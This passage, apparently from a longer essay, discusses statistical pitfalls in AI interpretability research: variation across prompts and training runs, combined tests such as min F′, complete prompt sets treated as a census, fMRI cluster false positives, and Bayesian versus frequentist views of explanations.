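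The same mistake is easy to make with rollouts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses more often when a prompt sounds threatening, and runs 10 threatening and 10 neutral prompts 1,000 times each. In truth, tone makes no difference, but refusal rates vary between prompts for other reasons, around an average of 50% and with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between the two groups then has two sources of error:

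- from rollouts, √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.7 points;
- from prompts, 5 × √(2/10), or 2.2 points.

A test based on rollouts alone treats any difference above 1.4 points as significant, and differences that large would occur about 55% of the time. Running each prompt 10,000 times would raise the share of significant results to about 85%, because the test would become more sensitive to accidental differences between the prompts. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found error rates at least 10 times the intended rate in extreme cases.

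One remedy is a test that allows for both sources of error. The statistic F is the squared difference d² divided by its squared standard error. F₁ uses the standard error across people and F₂ the standard error across words. A combined statistic, min F′, adds the two squared errors:

min F′ = d² / (SE₁² + SE₂²) = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ and F₂ are both 4.2 with about 40 degrees of freedom, each is just significant, but min F′ is only 2.1, with a p-value of about 0.15. Passing the two separate tests is therefore weaker evidence than passing the combined one. In interpretability, training runs would replace people and prompts would replace words.

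The combined test, min F′, can be too strict. Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when words differ little, or when the effect differs little between people. Raaijmakers also objected that psychologists seldom draw their words at random, and instead match the words in the two conditions or rotate them so that each word appears in both. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers concluded that the test across people is enough if the experimenter has matched the words carefully, and that min F′ is for cases where matching is impossible or doubtful.

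Interpretability researchers can match prompts very closely, for example by writing a threatening and a neutral version of each scenario. Comparing the two versions removes differences in how often the scenarios provoke refusals in general. But tone might matter in some scenarios and not in others, and matching doesn't remove that variation. To support a claim about new scenarios, researchers still need to test the average difference between versions against how much that difference varies across scenarios.

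### When the prompts are the whole population

Some prompt sets are a census rather than a sample. With 100 names, 10 places and 10 objects, one sentence pattern about Mary and John gives 100 × 99 × 10 × 10 = 990,000 prompts, and a researcher could run them all. GPT-2 small assigns the same probabilities to the same sentence each time, apart from rounding, so the average effect of removing an attention head over these prompts would have no sampling error, and a p-value for it would be meaningless.

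If the researcher ran only n of the N prompts, chosen at random, the standard error would be

(standard deviation / √n) × √(1 − n/N).

The second factor is nearly 1 for a small sample, 0.71 when the sample contains half the prompts, and 0 when it contains all of them. *Interpretability As A Science*, a blog post on hypothesis testing for neural networks, describes machine learning as unique because the entire "world" of possible inputs and activations is defined and a researcher can in principle compute statistics for the whole population.

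The precision does not apply to claims about other sentence patterns, for which the study has only one independent unit, however many names it tried. If the model samples its answers, even a complete set of prompts leaves some error from the rollouts. A census can also measure the wrong thing, since another ablation method might have given different values for all 990,000 effects.

Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends Clark's argument from words to everything a researcher holds constant. Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely allow for differences between people, but few allow for differences between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. Ignoring these differences can greatly increase false positives and encourage sweeping conclusions.

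For a language model, the sources of variation would include the wording of the instructions, the model that judges the answers and the software around the agent. Suppose removing a feature lowers a model's success rate by 10 points, with a standard error of 1 point from rollouts and 2 from tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. But suppose all the tasks used one form of instructions, and the effect varies between reasonable forms with a standard deviation of 8 points. For a claim about instructions in general, the standard error is √(1² + 2² + 8²), or 8.3 points, and the interval runs from −6 to 26. A researcher could not detect this variation from data on one form, just as they could not detect variation between training runs from a single run. Spreading the same tasks over 16 forms would lower the standard error to 3 points.

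Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reject this diagnosis. They argue that Yarkoni's approach can't work for the hypothetical concepts psychologists use, because nobody can define all the possible ways of measuring such a concept. The objection applies to interpretability claims about deception, since no one can list every situation that would count as deception and sample from them at random. But a researcher can list many forms of instructions or sentence patterns and draw from that list. Where no list exists, a sensible substitute is to vary the prompts deliberately and report the result for each kind, without giving an interval for deception as a whole.

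### A standard test that failed on null data

Brain imaging shows the risk of relying on tests whose assumptions nobody has checked on realistic data. A whole-brain scan can involve about 50,000 voxels, as *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, and a Bonferroni correction misses many real effects because it ignores how similar neighbouring voxels are. Researchers therefore often test clusters. They keep the voxels that pass a threshold, then check whether any connected group is larger than chance would produce. A formula gives the sizes expected by chance, based on assumptions about how activity varies across space.

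In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues checked the formula using scans of people at rest. Since these people had no task, the researchers could invent the timing of one, run the usual analysis and count any group-level activation as a false positive. They varied the invented task, the smoothing of the images, the threshold and the type of comparison.

According to the summary in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, tests of the highest peak of activity kept false positives at an acceptable rate, but tests of cluster size did not if the first threshold was low. The article defends the underlying theory, arguing that this failure was well known and that the formula relies on approximations.

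The defence is fair as far as the theory goes, but many researchers were using lenient thresholds. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 270 of 388 studies tested clusters. Of these, 121 used a first threshold more lenient than 0.001, and another 21 didn't report one. Users of one software package mostly kept its default of 0.01.

Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the check's outcome also depends heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the images. Eklund and colleagues had left this setting at its default. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, later examined further criticisms, including some about the invented tasks and noise from the body.

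Interpretability researchers could easily repeat the original mistake, for example by treating a long stretch of text as meaningful because a feature's score stays above a threshold throughout it. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so such stretches will also occur by chance. Researchers can address this by running the complete analysis many times on data without the effect, such as scores from unrelated features. With 1,000 runs, they could estimate a false positive rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. As in the earlier permutation tests, the null data must preserve the similarity between neighbouring tokens.

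### What is easier and what is harder with networks

Unlike psychologists and neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can easily generate new data without recruiting volunteers or protecting animals, and they can record every activation in the network. Running a null model may also take almost no compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the position paper that tested probes on a randomised BERT, points out that some of its comparisons need at most one extra pass through the network and no retraining.

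Exact interventions may be interpretability's greatest advantage over other sciences. A medical trial can't observe the same patient with and without the drug, but a researcher can run the same input through a network twice and change one component the second time. Suppose the margin between two actions has a standard deviation of 2 across tasks, and the margins with and without the component have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference is 2 × 2² = 8 if each version runs on different tasks, but 8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8 if both run on the same tasks. Without pairing, each version would need ten times as many tasks to give the same precision. The benefit of pairing shrinks over a long rollout, because one changed action can lead the agent into a completely different situation.

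*Interpretability As A Science* also suggests that researchers pool their failures, so that each wrong guess about what part of a network does could become one observation in another researcher's null distribution. But people test the guesses they find promising, so the pooled failures would be a demanding comparison rather than a random one. The post warns that overlapping paths through a network have correlated values.

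The size of the search is a much harder problem in interpretability than in most sciences. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's study, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Correcting for every possible circuit is impractical, so researchers have to limit the search beforehand or test the chosen circuit on new data.

Removing an important component from a network may change nothing because another component takes over, which researchers call the *hydra effect*. So while a drug that does nothing on average is probably useless, a null result from removing one component is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Removing components in pairs would help, but 20,000 features form about 200 million pairs.

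Models also go out of date quickly. Testing more prompts on Llama 2, the 2023 model in the steering studies, wouldn't show how well steering works in this year's models. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a public system for continuously reviewing findings, partly because the apparent validity of a result can change quickly. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their different methods made them impossible to compare. A smaller standard error in either study would not have resolved the contradiction.

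Lan and colleagues look to other fields for reporting and review standards as well as tests. Their examples include GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and MIAME, which specifies the minimum that biologists must report about an experiment measuring gene activity. Such standards seem to carry over more easily than a particular test because they don't depend on the sampling method.

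### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the most ambitious use of statistics. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, whose job is to answer questions about that network, including what would happen after an intervention. A researcher has to specify three things: which questions matter and how often each is asked, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then

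L(e) = average over the questions of the error between the network's answer and e's answer.

The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. Familiar measures are special cases of L. For example, L is a probe's error rate when the answers to the questions are labels and the allowed explanations are linear classifiers.

The paper separates four kinds of failure. The examples in the table are invented.

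| Failure | Example | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The 52% would be 50% on other tasks | Yes, if it comes from new tasks |
| Misspecification | No single feature predicts the agent's choices well, because they depend on combinations | No, the researcher needs a richer kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Two features predict the choices equally well | No, the researcher needs a different question, usually an intervention |
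| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The feature predicts the action, and the paper reports that it causes the action | No, either the measurement or the claim has to change |

Most of the methods in the earlier sections deal with estimation error. Null models help with the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem.

It also distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. The first, *underspecification*, affects probes and similar methods when many predictive rules fit the same data. Allowing fewer kinds of rule helps. The second, *overdetermination*, affects ablation and circuit discovery when several parts of the network can each produce the behaviour, and better interventions help with this.

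How often a study asks each question matters a lot in practice. In the earlier example, units A and B both copy the input, and an explanation that mentions only A fails when the researcher forces B to 1 and the input is 0. If only 1% of the questions force B to 1 and the input is 0 half the time, the explanation is wrong on 0.5% of questions. A researcher would need about 600 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The formula makes the choice of questions visible but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't prevent anyone from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation.

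The paper excludes exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The last exclusion could matter for agents, because their actions determine their next inputs. A researcher can avoid this problem by treating the agent and its environment as one system, but the result then applies only to that environment.

### Explanations as descriptive statistics

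Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, make the more modest proposal that an explanation is a statistic of a function. An explanation method reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, just as a mean reduces a dataset to one number. Error rates and fairness measures are statistics in the same sense, and none of them is an "explanation" in any deeper way.

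Bordt and colleagues say a statistic has an *interpretation* only if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation meets this test because it shows what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Attribution methods generally don't meet it, because they are all supposed to show which inputs are important but give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several separate definitions turned out to be equivalent.

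They also doubt that benchmarks can supply the missing meaning. The mean and the median answer different questions and have well-understood limits, so nobody would benchmark them against each other to find out which describes incomes better. They advise researchers to state the exact question first and, if a direct measure of the property exists, such as a fairness metric, to use it instead of inferring the property from an explanation.

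*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for questions about what a network does on ordinary inputs, but objects that many interpretability claims are about interventions and need a causal model. The two positions are closer than this objection suggests, because Bordt and colleagues allow some statistics to depend on a network's internal parameters, which would include the average effect of removing a component. They disagree about what to examine when a researcher goes on to claim that the component "implements" a step. Bordt and colleagues would ask what "implements" means, while *Dead Salmons* would call for considering what else could have produced the same effect.

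### Better methods, true mechanisms or useful results

Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without any general appeal to statistics. *Dead Salmons* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies, invented one at a time. That is mostly right, although better tools can also fix problems that testing can't. For example, if features mix several concepts, testing them more carefully won't separate the concepts.

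Mechanistic realists believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. On this view, having several equally good explanations means that the work is unfinished. The paper allows that a true algorithm may exist, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles it out. A preference for simplicity may not be enough, as the example of A and B showed.

Others judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. This avoids arguments about the true mechanism, but showing that an explanation is useful also requires a comparison, as the extra advice in the Diplomacy study showed.

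Bogdan recommends simple tests on one average per independent unit. For unusual analyses, he recommends permutation tests, because they can reveal results that the analysis procedure itself creates. He thinks Bayesian methods are rarely worth the loss of clarity.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives each possible explanation a prior probability, multiplies it by how probable the data are under that explanation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This method suits non-identifiability well, as in the example of the two units. A researcher who likes simple explanations might give A alone a prior probability of 40%, B alone 40%, and both together 20%.

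| Evidence | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Any number of ordinary inputs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Output is 1 when the input is 0 and B is forced to 1 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Output is 1 when the input is 0 and A is forced to 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, a million uninformative observations leave the researcher exactly as uncertain as before, which shows the method's value. The probabilities can also guide the choice of the next experiment. In a real network, however, the researcher can't list every explanation, and an explanation missing from the list can never gain probability.

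A Bayesian version of the earlier multilevel model puts a prior on the variation between tasks, prompts and training runs. Like the adjustment that Greenland and Robins recommended, it moves noisy estimates towards the average. When there are few groups, the prior keeps the model from estimating the variation as zero. If a study has only one training run, a prior based on studies with several can supply a plausible range for the variation between runs. The resulting interval is suitably wide, but its width comes from those other studies, and researchers should tell readers this. When there are many tasks and one simple comparison, the Bayesian result will usually be close to Bogdan's average, which is easier to check.

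### One dataset, different advice

Suppose removing feature A lowers an agent's success rate by 6 percentage points over 20 tasks, with a standard error of 3 points. Removing feature B has the same effect. Removing a random feature lowers success by 4 points on average, and the true effects of random features have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Position | What to report about A | What to do next |
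|---|---|---|
| Simple tests on averages | A fall of 6 points, p = 0.06 | Run 60 more tasks; the same estimate would then have a p-value of about 0.0001 |
| Descriptive statistics | How far success falls on these tasks without A | State which question this answers, and avoid the word "important" |
| Statistical-causal estimates | 2 points more than a random feature, with B as an equal candidate | Remove A and B together, and try other interventions |
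| Bayesian multilevel model | A best estimate of 4.6 points, give or take 1.7, if random features serve as the prior | Choose the experiment that would reduce the uncertainty most |
| Better methods | A provisional result | Repeat the search with a better autoencoder |
| Mechanistic realism | No mechanism yet | Trace how A and B affect the action |
| Practical usefulness | Nothing until A helps with a task | Compare a monitor based on A with one that reads the agent's text |

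The first and third rows conflict most. Running sixty more tasks could make it almost certain that removing A does some harm. But if the effects of random features are roughly normally distributed, about one in six would lower success by 6 points or more when removed, and running more tasks would not make A unusual. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent can do without A should run the extra tasks. For a claim that A has a special role, the comparison with random features should come first, since it might show that the extra tasks aren't worth running.
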